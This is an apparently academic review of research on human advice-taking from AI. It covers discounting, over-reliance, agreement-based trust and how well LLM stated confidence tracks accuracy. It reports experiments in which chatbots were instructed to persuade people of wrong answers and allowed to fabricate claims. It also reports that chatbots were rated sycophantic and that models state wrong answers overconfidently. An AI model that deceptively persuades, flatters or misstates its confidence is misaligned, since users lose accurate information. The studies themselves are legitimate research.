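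In the first experiment, with 46 participants, the advisors were on average as accurate as the people they advised, so participants should have given their advice a weight of about 0.5, but they gave it 0.36. Advice still raised their accuracy from 42% to 51%. With the most accurate advisor, they gained 16 points but finished 12 points below the benchmark and 6 points below the advisor, so they would have done better by copying all its answers. They fell short of the benchmark by 8 points with the high-resolution advisor and by 4 with the one that matched them. With the least accurate advisor, they fell short by almost nothing, because its advice could do little to improve their accuracy.

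According to the regression estimates, a 20-point advantage in accuracy raised the weight participants gave the advisor by about 0.06, when it should have raised it by about 0.17. A 20-point advantage in average confidence also raised the weight by about 0.06, although an advisor that is always more confident is no more likely to be right. Participants responded too little to changes in the advisor's confidence from one trial to the next, which were informative. This shortfall from the benchmark was seven times as large as the shortfall in their response to changes in their own confidence.

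Showing participants each advisor's performance did not bring their weights closer to the benchmark overall. Zonca and colleagues ran a second experiment, with 43 new participants, in case those in the first had not worked out how good each advisor was. Before each block, they displayed both parties' accuracy and average confidence, along with a graph of each party's resolution. The instructions explained how to read this information but not how to use it. The average weight was 0.35, and participants still lost 10 points of accuracy with the best advisor.

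People differed widely in how well they used advice. Across both experiments, the third of participants whose weights were closest to the benchmark gained 13 points from advice on average. The third whose weights were furthest from it gained between 0 and 2 points with most advisors and lost 4 with the least accurate one.

### Why people discount advice

Participants in the first experiment did not think they were better than their advisors, which would have been one explanation for discounting advice. After each block, they estimated their own accuracy at 55% on average and the advisors' at 56%, and they recognised that the most accurate advisor was better than they were. In the second experiment, participants saw the actual figures. Participants who were more overconfident about their own answers discounted advice more, but only by about 0.03.

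Yaniv has suggested that judges discount advice because they know the reasons for their own estimate but not the advisor's. This is plausible for the date of a historical event, but people have few reasons to draw on when they judge moving dots they saw for half a second. Participants also underused the advisor's confidence rating, even though it showed them how strong the advisor's evidence was. A weaker version of the explanation is still plausible, because a judge feels her own certainty directly but can only read the advisor's on a screen.

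People might also discount advice as a sensible precaution against bad advisors, though this is probably not the main cause. The advisors studied had no motives, performed steadily and had visible track records, so if caution were the main cause, discounting should have largely disappeared in the second experiment. Caution may still add to discounting when the judge has no record to look at. Yaniv and Kleinberger's view that advisors lose a good reputation faster than they gain one depends on similar caution.

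A fourth possibility is that people anchor on their first estimate and adjust too little from it. Zonca and colleagues connect this to behavioural attenuation, a general tendency to respond too weakly to relevant information when it is hard to process. Attenuation explains why participants treated good and bad advisors too much alike, but not why they settled around 0.36 instead of 0.5. Zonca and colleagues attribute that to an egocentric bias, which describes the pattern more than it explains it.

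### Whether an AI label changes the weight

The participants knew that these advisors were artificial, and on average they gave the advice almost the same weight as the 37% in the meta-analysis for neutrally described advisors. The tasks are too different for a strict comparison, but there is no sign that people gave advice much less weight because it came from a machine.

In 2015, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey described algorithm aversion, people's reluctance to rely on a statistical model after seeing it make mistakes, even when they had also seen it outperform a human forecaster. In 2019, Logg, Minson and Moore reported algorithm appreciation, finding that people gave numerical advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than from other people. The two findings are compatible because the reluctant participants in the 2015 study had seen the algorithm make mistakes,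 while those in the 2019 study had not. Someone who asks a chatbot about boilers for the first time is more like the 2019 participants, although a chatbot can also argue for its answer, whereas the algorithms in these studies only produced numbers.

*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) compared participants who discussed a donation with a chatbot, discussed it with another person, or received no advice before deciding. Participants rated the chatbots as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisors, but also as more sycophantic. In the chat logs, the chatbots shared more facts and more often stated an opinion and justified it. Yet donation decisions didn't differ between the three groups, so participants trusted the AI advisors more without relying on them more. The result is weaker evidence about factual advice,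 since a donation has no correct answer for the advisor to know.

### Overconfidence or distrust of the AI

People may give advice little weight because they think too little of it or too much of their own evidence, and the weight alone isn't enough to tell which. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) separated the two causes in a fact-checking experiment. In its first stage, 1,501 people each assessed 30 statements from Wikipedia material. For each statement, they saw GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that it was true, could look the statement up online, and entered their own estimate. They earned more for accurate answers and learned after each answer whether the statement was true.

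Participants classified 73.5% of the statements correctly, almost the same as the 73.3% they would have got by always siding with the AI, but how they compared with the AI depended on how sure it was. When the AI was very unsure, at 50%, participants were right 62% of the time, so their own judgment added information. When it put the probability below 33% or above 69%, they did worse than they would have by following it. They were also far too confident, since 29% of the statements they called definitely false were true.

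In a second stage, Agarwal and colleagues showed people some statements without the AI's assessment, which let them estimate how people combined the AI's information with their own. The simplest version of the model uses odds, so a probability of 80% becomes 4 to 1. If true and false statements are equally common, someone following Bayes' rule multiplies the odds from two independent pieces of evidence. Someone who overweights or underweights a piece of evidence in effect raises its odds to a power above or below 1 before multiplying.

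Agarwal and colleagues compare their estimates of these powers with those from a 2023 study of professional radiologists, on which Agarwal also worked. The last column of the table applies each pair to an invented case in which the AI gives a statement an 80% probability of being true and the person's own evidence implies 30%.

| | Power on the AI's odds | Power on own odds | Resulting probability |
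|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | 1 | 1 | 63% |
| Online fact-checkers | 0.8 | 1.6 | 44% |
| Radiologists | 0.26 | 0.87 | 41% |

Both groups would reject a statement they should have accepted, but for different reasons. The fact-checkers give the AI's advice nearly as much weight as they should but greatly overrate their own evidence. The radiologists weigh their own evidence about right but largely disregard the AI. In a fuller version of the model, correcting the fact-checkers' overconfidence would raise their accuracy by 1.7 points, out of a possible 2.2, while correcting their slight underweighting of the AI's advice would raise it by 0.1.

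Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals may understand their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs may trust outside advice but misjudge their own abilities. The fact-checkers also had unusually good reason to believe the AI, because they read in the instructions that its probabilities were calibrated and took a quiz to check that they understood this. People who use a chatbot without that assurance might give its advice too little weight as well as overrate their own judgment.

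Under-responding to an AI's assessments reduces people's accuracy more as the AI improves. In an August 2026 revision of the paper, Agarwal and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Sol, which classified 86.4% of statements correctly on its own with web search. If people responded to its assessments as they had to GPT-4o's, they would be right only 83.0% of the time.

### When people follow wrong answers

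Other experiments appear to show the opposite problem. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave people seven reasoning problems, each with a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known problem of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult a version of ChatGPT on the same screen. Hidden instructions made it give, at random, either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation either way.

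In the first study, 238 people had access to the chatbot and 121 did not. Those with access opened it on slightly more than half of the problems. When they opened it, they followed its advice 92.7% of the time if it was right and 79.8% of the time if it was wrong.

| | Share of problems answered correctly |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available and set to be right | 71.0% |
| Chatbot available and set to be wrong | 31.5% |

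Shaw and Nave call this cognitive surrender, meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. However, the 79.8% figure covers only the problems where participants chose to ask the chatbot, and they didn't record their own answers first, so we can't tell how many changed their minds. The chatbot's wrong answers were the ones people tend to give anyway. Without it, participants got 54% of the problems wrong, so many of those who "followed" the chatbot may have already agreed with it. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm.

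Relying on the chatbot was not obviously foolish either. If it was right half the time, people who had access to it answered about 51% of the problems correctly, slightly more than those without it. But they failed to tell its good answers from its bad ones. Their confidence also averaged 77%, compared with 65% for people without the chatbot, a far larger difference than the gain in accuracy could justify.

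In a later study with 450 people, Shaw and Nave paid one group for correct answers and told them after each problem whether they had been right. This group rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% in the group without payment or feedback, but still followed most of the wrong answers it asked for. It also followed right answers slightly more often, so its members were better at telling right advice from wrong and not just more suspicious. Because they received both payment and feedback, it's unclear which helped. In another study, a 30-second time limit lowered accuracy but didn't reliably change how well people distinguished right advice from wrong.

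### Why discounting and over-reliance can both occur

The experiments asked people to do quite different things.

| | What the person had before deciding | What the AI supplied | Main error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zonca and colleagues | An estimate of their own | A direction and a confidence rating | Moved too little towards good advice |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Often, evidence they had looked up | A probability | Overrated their own evidence |
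| Shaw and Nave | Often, only a hunch | An answer with an explanation | Adopted wrong answers |

One difference is the form of the advice. A judge who sees only a number has no argument to evaluate and can settle on a figure between the advice and her own estimate, but she has to choose between two solutions to a riddle. If one of them comes with an explanation that sounds right, reading it can feel like checking the answer. In the experiments by Shaw and Nave, the explanation often supported what the reader's intuition already suggested, which made an error harder to notice. But an argument isn't always enough to change what people do. The chatbots that Maier and colleagues tested argued at length and had no detectable effect on donations.

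The other difference is how confident people are in their own views. In the meta-analysis, when participants knew nothing useful about the advisor, they gave advice a weight of 35% on questions with a definite answer but 55% on subjective or uncertain ones. In the fact-checking experiment, participants reported using outside sources for 64% of the statements, and they overrated their own evidence. Shaw and Nave's participants could choose whether to ask, and many of those who asked were probably stuck. In the first study, people who scored higher on a test of fluid intelligence were less likely to follow the chatbot's wrong answers, while people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow them.

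People discount AI advice even when they haven't committed to an answer first, though committing may strengthen the effect. Agarwal and colleagues showed participants the AI's probability before they gave any answer, and the participants still responded to it too weakly. The same participants spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI rated it certainly true than when the AI gave it a 50% chance. So people can put less effort into a question because of an AI's advice and still give too much weight to the little they find out themselves.

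None of these experiments varied both the form of the advice and the person's confidence on the same questions, so this account is an inference from comparing them. It suggests the homeowner's decision could depend on whether she guessed a price before asking. If she guessed £3,000, she might give the chatbot's £4,200 the usual weight of 0.37, settle on about £3,440 and turn down the plumber's offer of £3,900. If she had no price in mind and the chatbot explained its figure in terms of labour and parts, she might well take £4,200 as the fair price and accept the offer.

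## Judging an advisor without learning who was right

The homeowner can't tell whether the chatbot's answer about her boiler is right, but she can see whether it matches her own. Over many questions, a judge who is usually right can learn something about an advisor from how often they agree, even if nobody tells her the correct answers. How much she learns depends on how good she is at the task and on whether the advisor tends to make the same mistakes she does.

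### What agreement reveals

Suppose a judge answers yes-or-no questions correctly with probability p, an advisor does so with probability a, and their errors are independent. They agree whenever both are right or both are wrong, so

chance of agreement = pa + (1 − p)(1 − a)

| | Agreement if the judge is right 50% of the time | If she is right 70% of the time | If she is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
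| Advisor right 90% of the time | 50% | 66% | 82% |
| Advisor right 50% of the time | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Advisor right 10% of the time | 50% | 34% | 18% |

A judge who is right 70% of the time will agree with the best of these advisors about twice as often as with the worst. But a judge who is only guessing will agree with each of the three half the time, so she can't use agreement to tell them apart.

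Agreement is a weak signal even for a competent judge. The formula rearranges to (1 − p) + (2p − 1)a, so for the 70% judge, each extra percentage point of advisor accuracy adds only 0.4 points of agreement. She would have to compare answers on about 100 questions to tell a 90% advisor from a coin flip, with a 5% risk of error either way. She would need only about 13 if she could see the correct answers. Telling a 90% advisor from an 80% one would take about 1,500 questions without the correct answers and about 130 with them.

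The judge can do better by taking her own confidence into account. Suppose she is right 90% of the time on half the questions and guesses on the other half, which makes her right 70% of the time overall. When she is guessing, agreement is no evidence of an advisor's accuracy. On the other questions, she will agree 82% of the time with an advisor who is right 90% of the time, and 50% of the time with one who flips a coin, so about 20 of those questions would be enough to tell the two advisors apart. Pescetelli and Yeung (2020), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, call this the agreement-in-confidence heuristic. It works only if the judge is more accurate when she feels more confident.

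Shared errors can make agreement misleading. An advisor that makes exactly the same mistakes as the judge who is right 70% of the time will always agree with her, while an independent advisor who is right 90% of the time will agree with her only 66% of the time. If she chooses by agreement, she will prefer the worse advisor. The homeowner would have this problem if she and the chatbot relied on the same old price guide, or if the chatbot adjusted its answer to match the guess she typed in.

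### Learning about advisors without feedback

Yaniv and Kleinberger tested whether people could learn how good an advisor was from repeated advice about the dates of historical events. Judges who received feedback learned a lot. Pálfi, Arora and Kostopoulou (2022), in *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement*, report that judges paired at random with a good advisor put an average weight of 0.52 on the advice, compared with 0.26 for those paired with a poor one.

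Judges also told good advisors from poor ones to some extent without feedback. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) summarises three explanations that Yaniv and Kleinberger considered. First, advisors gave a range as well as a best guess, and a range as wide as 1100 to 2020 suggests that the advisor has no idea. Second, a guess of 1450 for the signing of the US constitution is obviously wrong even to someone who doesn't know the date. Third, a guess of 1778 might jog the judge's own memory and so seem credible. A bare yes or no offers much less such evidence.

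Pescetelli and Yeung used a task with two possible answers. Participants saw two boxes of dots for a fraction of a second, chose the one with more dots, and said how sure they were. One of four virtual advisors, each with a photograph and a voice, then agreed or disagreed, beginning with "I'm sure" or "I think". The program adjusted the difficulty so that everyone's first answers were right about 70% of the time.

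In the first experiment, two advisors were right 80% of the time and two were right 60% of the time, and their errors were independent of the participant's. Half of the 46 participants heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong, and the rest heard nothing. The more accurate advisors had more influence on both groups, and Pescetelli and Yeung found no reliable difference between the groups. This is quite impressive, because by the formula the more accurate advisors should have agreed with participants only about 8 percentage points more often than the less accurate ones. But each participant had about 100 encounters with each advisor, far more than most people will have with a chatbot on one narrow kind of question.

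A second experiment separated agreement from accuracy. One advisor was right 80% of the time but agreed with the participant only 60% of the time, because it rarely repeated the participant's mistakes. Another was right 60% of the time but agreed 80% of the time, because it repeated most of them. Without feedback, participants rated advisors that agreed with them more often as more competent, whether or not they were accurate. Accuracy had a small effect on participants' decisions, but agreement had a larger one. Feedback made accuracy matter much more in the ratings, though participants still rated advisors somewhat higher for agreeing with them.

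The best evidence that people weigh agreement by their own confidence comes from a third experiment, in which all three advisors had the same accuracy and the same overall rate of agreement. One agreed more often when participants were right and confident, another when they were right but unsure, and the third's agreement didn't depend on confidence. Without feedback, the advisor that shared participants' confident opinions had the most influence. With feedback, participants gave their highest ratings to the advisor that supported them when they were unsure, whose advice also added most to what they knew. However, each group had only about 25 people, and the no-feedback group also rated the advisor that supported them when they were unsure slightly above the one whose agreement didn't depend on confidence, which the theory doesn't predict.

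### Choosing between an agreeing advisor and an accurate one

People often choose whom to ask as well as how much to believe the answer. In *Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy*, Jaquiery and Yeung (2024) let participants get to know two computer-generated advisors, then choose which one would advise them on each new question. Their nine experiments, with 360 participants, used either the dots task or questions about the dates of historical events. The table shows how often participants chose the advisor named first.

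| Choice | Dots, no feedback | Dates, no feedback | Dates, feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| More accurate or less accurate | 57% | 45% (not reliable) | 67% |
| More agreeing or less agreeing | 61% | 63% | 52% (not reliable) |
| Accurate or agreeing | 54% (not reliable) | 49% (not reliable) | 83% |

Without feedback, participants could pick out the more accurate advisor in the dots task but not in the dates task. A simple explanation, based on the agreement formula, is that participants' own first answers were right 71% of the time for dots but only 59% of the time for before-or-after questions about dates. The accurate advisor therefore agreed with them more often than the inaccurate one did by about 8 percentage points in the dots task, but only about 4 in the dates task. Participants in the dates task also had only 15 questions with each advisor in which to notice the difference.

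The bottom row is harder to explain. Without feedback, participants had no preference on average, although they would have preferred the agreeing advisor if they had simply used agreement to judge accuracy. Individuals differed greatly, with some always choosing the accurate advisor and others always choosing the agreeing one. Jaquiery and Yeung suggest that some participants may have become suspicious of an advisor that agreed with them even when they were very unsure. With feedback, participants chose the accurate advisor 83% of the time.

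### Agreement with a machine

People judge machines by agreement too. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, asked 301 online workers to predict, before and after seeing a model's answer, whether people at a speed-dating event wanted to see their dates again. The first 20 were cases people usually felt confident about. The model matched the majority's usual answer on 40%, 70% or 100% of them, depending on the group, but its accuracy was 70% in every group.

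The workers then moved on to 10 cases that people usually found difficult, where the model made the same predictions for every group. Those whose model had agreed with them most switched to its answer significantly more often than those whose model had agreed least. They also thought it was more accurate, although the models were equally accurate. More past agreement made them more likely to follow the model, whether it was right or wrong.

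In a second experiment, Lu and Yin told workers after the first 20 cases that the model had been right on either 50% or 80% of them. How much workers relied on the model then depended on that figure, and their past agreement with it no longer had a reliable effect. In a third experiment, disagreeing with the model on cases they felt sure about made workers rely on it less, but only if they had also felt sure about the cases where they agreed. This showed that people don't simply add up confident agreements and subtract confident disagreements.

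People may still prefer a machine that makes familiar mistakes even after seeing the correct answers to individual questions. *Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines* (Grgić-Hlača, Castelluccia and Gummadi, 2022) compared equally accurate decision aids. Some made mistakes on questions that most people get wrong, and others on questions that most people get right. Participants saw the correct answer to each of the first 25 questions, then answered 25 more without feedback. They considered the aids with human-like errors more accurate and were more likely to accept advice from those aids when it contradicted their own view. Yet the aids with unfamiliar errors improved participants' accuracy slightly more, because their advice differed from people's answers more often and so gave more chances to correct mistakes.

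### Assistants that are always right or always wrong

A chatbot can defend its answer and respond to objections, which might help people notice a bad advisor or help the bad advisor persuade them. Jones and colleagues tested this in four experiments. Participants first answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, each with two possible answers, and rated their confidence. They then discussed five questions with an advisor, for up to five minutes each, and could change their answer after each conversation. In the first two experiments, the advisor was GPT-4.5, which was told to argue as persuasively as it could for an assigned answer and was allowed to make things up. Participants knew only that the advisor "may not always be correct".

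The first four conversations established the advisor's record. They covered four questions that the participant had answered confidently, two correctly and two incorrectly. An always-right assistant agreed with her two right answers and disagreed with her two wrong ones, while an always-wrong assistant did the opposite. A half-right assistant also agreed with her twice and disagreed twice. All three agreed with her equally often, so participants could not use the rate of agreement to tell them apart.

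The fifth conversation tested what participants had learned, using a question they felt very unsure of. The assistant always argued against their answer and was right half the time, whatever its earlier record. The table shows how often participants ended up with the assistant's answer.

| | Always right before | Half right before | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, with feedback | 95% | 80% | 61% |
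| Experiment 2, without feedback | 90% | 88% | 89% |

In the first experiment, 123 participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, and they relied less on assistants with worse records. In the second, 128 participants followed the same procedure without seeing the correct answers, and the assistant's record made no difference to how much they relied on it. Jones and colleagues had expected participants to notice at least some indirect signs of unreliability.

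Even with feedback, participants trusted the always-wrong assistant too much. Their confidence in their own answer to the fifth question averaged 21% on a scale where 0% meant a pure guess, which corresponds to thinking it about 60% likely to be right. Suppose someone began by expecting the assistant to be right 80% of the time, as firmly as if she had seen 10 of its answers marked. After four errors in a row, she should expect it to be right 57% of the time, slightly less than the 60% for her own answer, so she should keep her own. Most participants switched to the assistant's answer instead. They may have found its arguments convincing, but the arguments weren't a good guide to the truth. Across all the groups in the first experiment, participants' accuracy on the final question was 51% before the conversation and 47% after it.

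### Confident answers and bare hints

The first two experiments took place at different times and tested participants on questions they were unsure about. In a third experiment, with 420 students, Jones and colleagues randomly decided who received feedback. The final question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, and the assistant always argued for the wrong answer. Some students talked with it, while others saw only a one-line hint from "the LLM Assistant" with what it said was the correct answer. The table shows how often students abandoned their right answer.

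| | Always right before | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, without feedback | 38% | 48% |
| Hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| Hint, without feedback | 19% | 16% |

Again, the record mattered only when students received feedback. The difference between 38% and 48% is not statistically reliable, so there is no sign that students preferred the always-wrong assistant.

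Talking to the assistant made it much more persuasive than a hint. The main analysis found no reliable difference between conversations and hints in how much the assistant's record affected students, so there was no clear evidence that conversations helped them judge its reliability. This suggests that students learned from feedback whether the assistant's answer was a good clue, much as they would have with any other source, and that its arguments separately made it more persuasive.

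Across the experiments, 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. A student who knew this would have had good reason to listen to any independent advisor that was right more than 55% of the time on such questions. Changing a confident answer after talking to an unfamiliar AI was therefore not obviously foolish, but students without feedback were no less willing to do so when the AI had been wrong every time.

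### Human advisors and first impressions

A fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisors, who were other participants with the same instructions to persuade. The participants were adults recruited online, and all the decision-makers received feedback. In the first four conversations, each advisor was either always right or right half the time. The final question was again one that participants felt confident about, but this time the advisor was right half the time.

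The AI was far more persuasive than human advisors from the start. In the first conversation, participants who disagreed with their advisor adopted its answer 83% of the time when it was an AI and 50% of the time when it was a person. The AI also gained more from a good record. By the final question, it persuaded 90% of participants if it had always been right and 55% if it had been right half the time. For human advisors, the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference too small to be reliable.

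These results don't show that people prefer advice because it comes from an AI. Participants didn't learn whether their advisor was an AI or a person, although 94% of those talking to the AI guessed correctly. Those talking to a person were about equally likely to guess either way, and their guess made no reliable difference to whether they were persuaded. The AI's messages were about four times as long as the human advisors' and included mathematics much more often. The human advisors had no special knowledge and often had to defend an answer they had not chosen. Even when their assigned answer was true, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with 5% for the AI. The results might be different if the AI were compared with experts.

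Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in AI advisors starts high and is "lost rather than gained". In the first experiment, reliance on the half-right and always-wrong assistants fell over the first four conversations as participants learned of their errors from feedback. In the second, which gave no feedback, reliance did not change systematically. The evidence that a good record adds little to reliance is weaker. In the fourth experiment, the increase from 83% to 90% for the always-right AI was not statistically reliable, but most of the first-conversation figures came from cases where the AI was arguing for the truth, which is easier. When it was equally likely to argue for either answer, it persuaded 74% of participants in the first conversation. By the final conversation, that figure had risen to 90% for an AI with a perfect record and fallen to 55% for one with a half-right record.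 Feedback may therefore raise reliance as well as lower it, though the evidence for the increase is less consistent.

The high starting point also seems to depend on conversation, since hearing which answer an AI favours is much less persuasive than having the AI argue for it. In the third experiment, students who disagreed with the AI's first hint adopted its answer only about 30% of the time.

### Noticing errors without acting on them

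Participants' opinions of the assistants were often more accurate than their behaviour suggested. In the first experiment, they rated how likely they would be to follow the always-wrong assistant's advice in a real situation at an average of 2.5 out of 7, but 61% had just followed it. In the second, participants without feedback recognised that the always-right assistant had said incorrect things less often than the others, yet relied on all three equally. A survey that measured only trust would have made these participants look more discerning than they were.

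Participants were much worse at working out why an assistant was wrong. With feedback, they thought it about equally likely that the always-wrong assistant was making honest mistakes and that somebody had told it to mislead them. The difference matters because a user might reasonably give an error-prone assistant another chance on an easier question, but not one that is trying to deceive her.

People also seemed able to resist some falsehoods without feedback. In the first conversations of the second experiment, before the assistant had any record, it won over 88% of participants who disagreed with it when it argued for the truth and 54% when it didn't. This advantage didn't appear in every comparison, and truth made no difference for bare hints. The advantage also depended heavily on how confident participants were in their own answer. Pooling the first and final conversations from all four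 experiments, Jones and colleagues estimated that arguing for the truth made an AI only about 1 percentage point more persuasive when participants were 50% confident, but 17 points more persuasive when they were 90% confident.

But people who resisted a false claim did not become more sceptical of the assistant afterwards. They may have been sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the assistant was unreliable. This could be why Pescetelli and Yeung's participants learned something without feedback over hundreds of trials, while participants in these experiments did not over four conversations.

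### How far the results apply to ordinary chatbots

An ordinary chatbot doesn't usually have instructions to argue for a randomly chosen answer, and it isn't wrong every time. Its mistakes may be harder to spot because they are rarer, or easier because it may defend them less persistently. Even with instructions to persuade, the assistants abandoned false positions in 8% of conversations but a true one in only 1 of 1,467. The first three experiments also used students, who weren't paid for correct answers and might have been more careful if more had been at stake. The fourth used a broader group of adults, but all the decision-makers received feedback, so it can't show whether such people would also fail to learn without it.

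The most important limitation is that the experimenters made agreement uninformative about the assistant's reliability. Four conversations full of arguments did not replace it as a guide. The results don't show that people ignore agreement when they judge an AI, and Lu and Yin found that people use it.

Agreement would have been little use for judging an advisor on these questions anyway. Participants' first answers were right about half the time, and their most confident ones only 55% of the time. By the formula, an independent advisor would have agreed with those confident answers on 55% of questions if it was always right and on 45% if it was always wrong. Someone who asks a chatbot mainly about things she doesn't know is in much the same position. Agreement is most informative on subjects she already knows well, where she least needs advice.

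## How well an AI's expressed confidence tracks its accuracy

A person who can't judge a chatbot by how often it agrees with her can still notice how sure it sounds. If the homeowner asks whether £3,900 is a fair price for the boiler, the chatbot might answer "yes, definitely" or "probably, though prices vary". That difference should matter less to her the more often the chatbot sounds just as definite when it is wrong.

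### The odds rule for confidence

Suppose an AI is right on 80% of questions like hers, so the odds that any one answer is right are 4 to 1. By Bayes' rule, when it sounds sure,

new odds = old odds × (share of right answers on which it sounds sure / share of wrong answers on which it sounds sure)

If a user starts out thinking an AI advisor's answer is 80% likely to be right, the odds are 4 to 1. If the advisor sounds sure on 95% of its right answers and 85% of its wrong ones, hearing a sure answer multiplies those odds by 95/85, or about 1.12. The odds rise to about 4.5 to 1, so a sure answer is right about 82% of the time, only slightly more than the original 80%. If the advisor instead sounds sure on 80% of its right answers and 20% of its wrong ones, the odds are multiplied by 4 and become 16 to 1, so a sure answer is right about 94% of the time.

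| When the AI sounds sure | Right when sure | Right when unsure | Share of answers that sound unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| On 95% of right and 85% of wrong answers | 82% | 57% | 7% |
| On 80% of right and 20% of wrong answers | 94% | 50% | 32% |

The first AI's doubts are worth taking seriously, but it rarely expresses any, and it states 17 of every 20 wrong answers as confidently as its right ones. Under the switching rule for yes-or-no questions, a judge who is 90% confident of the opposite answer should keep it when the first AI sounds sure, but switch when the second one does.

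A judge who has never seen the AI's record doesn't know which of the two she has. If she thinks they are equally likely, she can imagine 100 answers from each. Of those 200 answers, 161 would sound sure, and 140 of those would be right, so she should put the chance that a sure answer is right at 87%. But that figure depends on her guess about how the AI sounds when it is wrong, so measurements of real models are useful.

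### Four signals of confidence

Researchers use the word "confidence" for several different things.

| Signal | How researchers obtain it | Whether a user can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Internal probability | Read off the probability the model gives each possible answer | Rarely |
| Stated confidence | Ask for a percentage along with the answer | If she asks |
| Hedges in ordinary prose | Note phrases such as "I'm not sure", or ask readers how likely the answer seems to be right | Yes |
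| Consistency | Ask the same question several times and count how often the answers match | If she repeats the question |

A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of one). In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 multiple-choice questions, took the probabilities of the letters A to D, and rescaled them to add up to 1. For short answers from GPT-4o, they showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and used the probability of "true".

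The probability a model assigns to its answer is a less reliable measure of confidence when the model reasons in writing first. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) point out that once a model has written that the answer should be C, the probability it then assigns to C is inflated. They also left out 54 responses in which models wrote something like "maybe" instead of giving a number, because they had no agreed way to score such hedges.

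Asking an AI the same question several times can reveal that a definite-looking answer is a guess. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to respond only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. However, a model that has learned a wrong date from its training text may repeat it every time, so consistent answers can still be wrong.

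The signals can also conflict. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) identifies one pattern in models' internal activity that carries well-calibrated information about whether an answer is right, and another that corresponds to the confidence the models state. The two patterns are almost unrelated, with a cosine similarity below 0.04, where 1 would mean they were the same. A stated 90% may therefore leave out much of what the model could have reported about its own reliability.

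### How to score confidence

The simplest score is the calibration gap, which is average confidence minus accuracy. It can hide large errors, because a model that is 20 points overconfident on half the questions and 20 points underconfident on the rest has a gap of zero. Expected calibration error avoids this problem. Researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, measure the size of the gap in each bin regardless of direction, and average these sizes. The score depends somewhat on where they set the bin boundaries.

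The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. An answer given at 90% confidence scores 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. Lower is better, and a model gets its best expected score by reporting the true probability that its answer is right.

The Brier score also improves with accuracy, so it isn't a pure measure of calibration. A model that is right 90% of the time and always gives 90% confidence scores 0.09, while one that is right half the time and always gives 50% confidence scores 0.25 (lower is better). Both are perfectly calibrated, and neither has any resolution.

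### Stated confidence in recent models

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, put 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions to 15 models, three times each, and asked for a percentage with every answer. The questions covered spatial reasoning, precise arithmetic, exact words from well-known books, and facts that the models had no way of knowing, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. These are some of the results, published in July 2026.

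| Who answered | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.103 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.103 |
| One human volunteer | 0.105 |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning effort | 0.117 |
| GPT-5, low reasoning effort | 0.141 |
| Random guessing at 25% confidence | 0.188 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.367 |

Five of the 15 models did worse than a random guesser who admits to guessing. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave a confidence of either about 25% or between 80% and 100% for nearly all its answers. A model would get the same score by giving 100% confidence every time and getting 37% of the questions wrong.

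The best scores do reflect some resolution. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was right on 82.7% of the questions, so it would have scored 0.143 by stating 82.7% confidence every time. The volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question, was right on only 70.5% and would have scored 0.208 by the same approach. The volunteer nearly tied with Gemini because their stated confidence was much better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The unknowable questions probably made resolution easier for everyone, because their wording alone shows that nobody could be expected to know the answer, which isn't true of a question about boiler prices.

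Michael and colleagues found that 11 models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, were overconfident on average, with a mean stated confidence of 88% and a mean accuracy of 79%. The gap depended on difficulty. The models were overconfident on hard logic problems but mostly underconfident on easier science and reading questions.

One experiment varied the difficulty without changing the subject by giving the models a person's sex and current age and asking them to guess the age of death. The models also estimated the probability that their guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The real probabilities came from US life tables.

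| Margin allowed | Average stated confidence | Real probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 34.2% | 9.6% |
| 20 years | 80.5% | 92.0% |

Between the hardest and easiest versions, the real probability of a correct answer rose by 82 points, while stated confidence rose by only 46. People show the same pattern, known as the hard-easy effect. A model's confidence is therefore most inflated on the questions it is most likely to get wrong, where a user most needs a warning.

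The five reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, did much better on this task than the six chat models. Their stated confidence had an average correlation of 0.94 with the real probability, compared with 0.48 for the chat models. The chat models averaged 66.5% confidence when the real figure was 52.8%, while the reasoning models were within a percentage point of the real figure.

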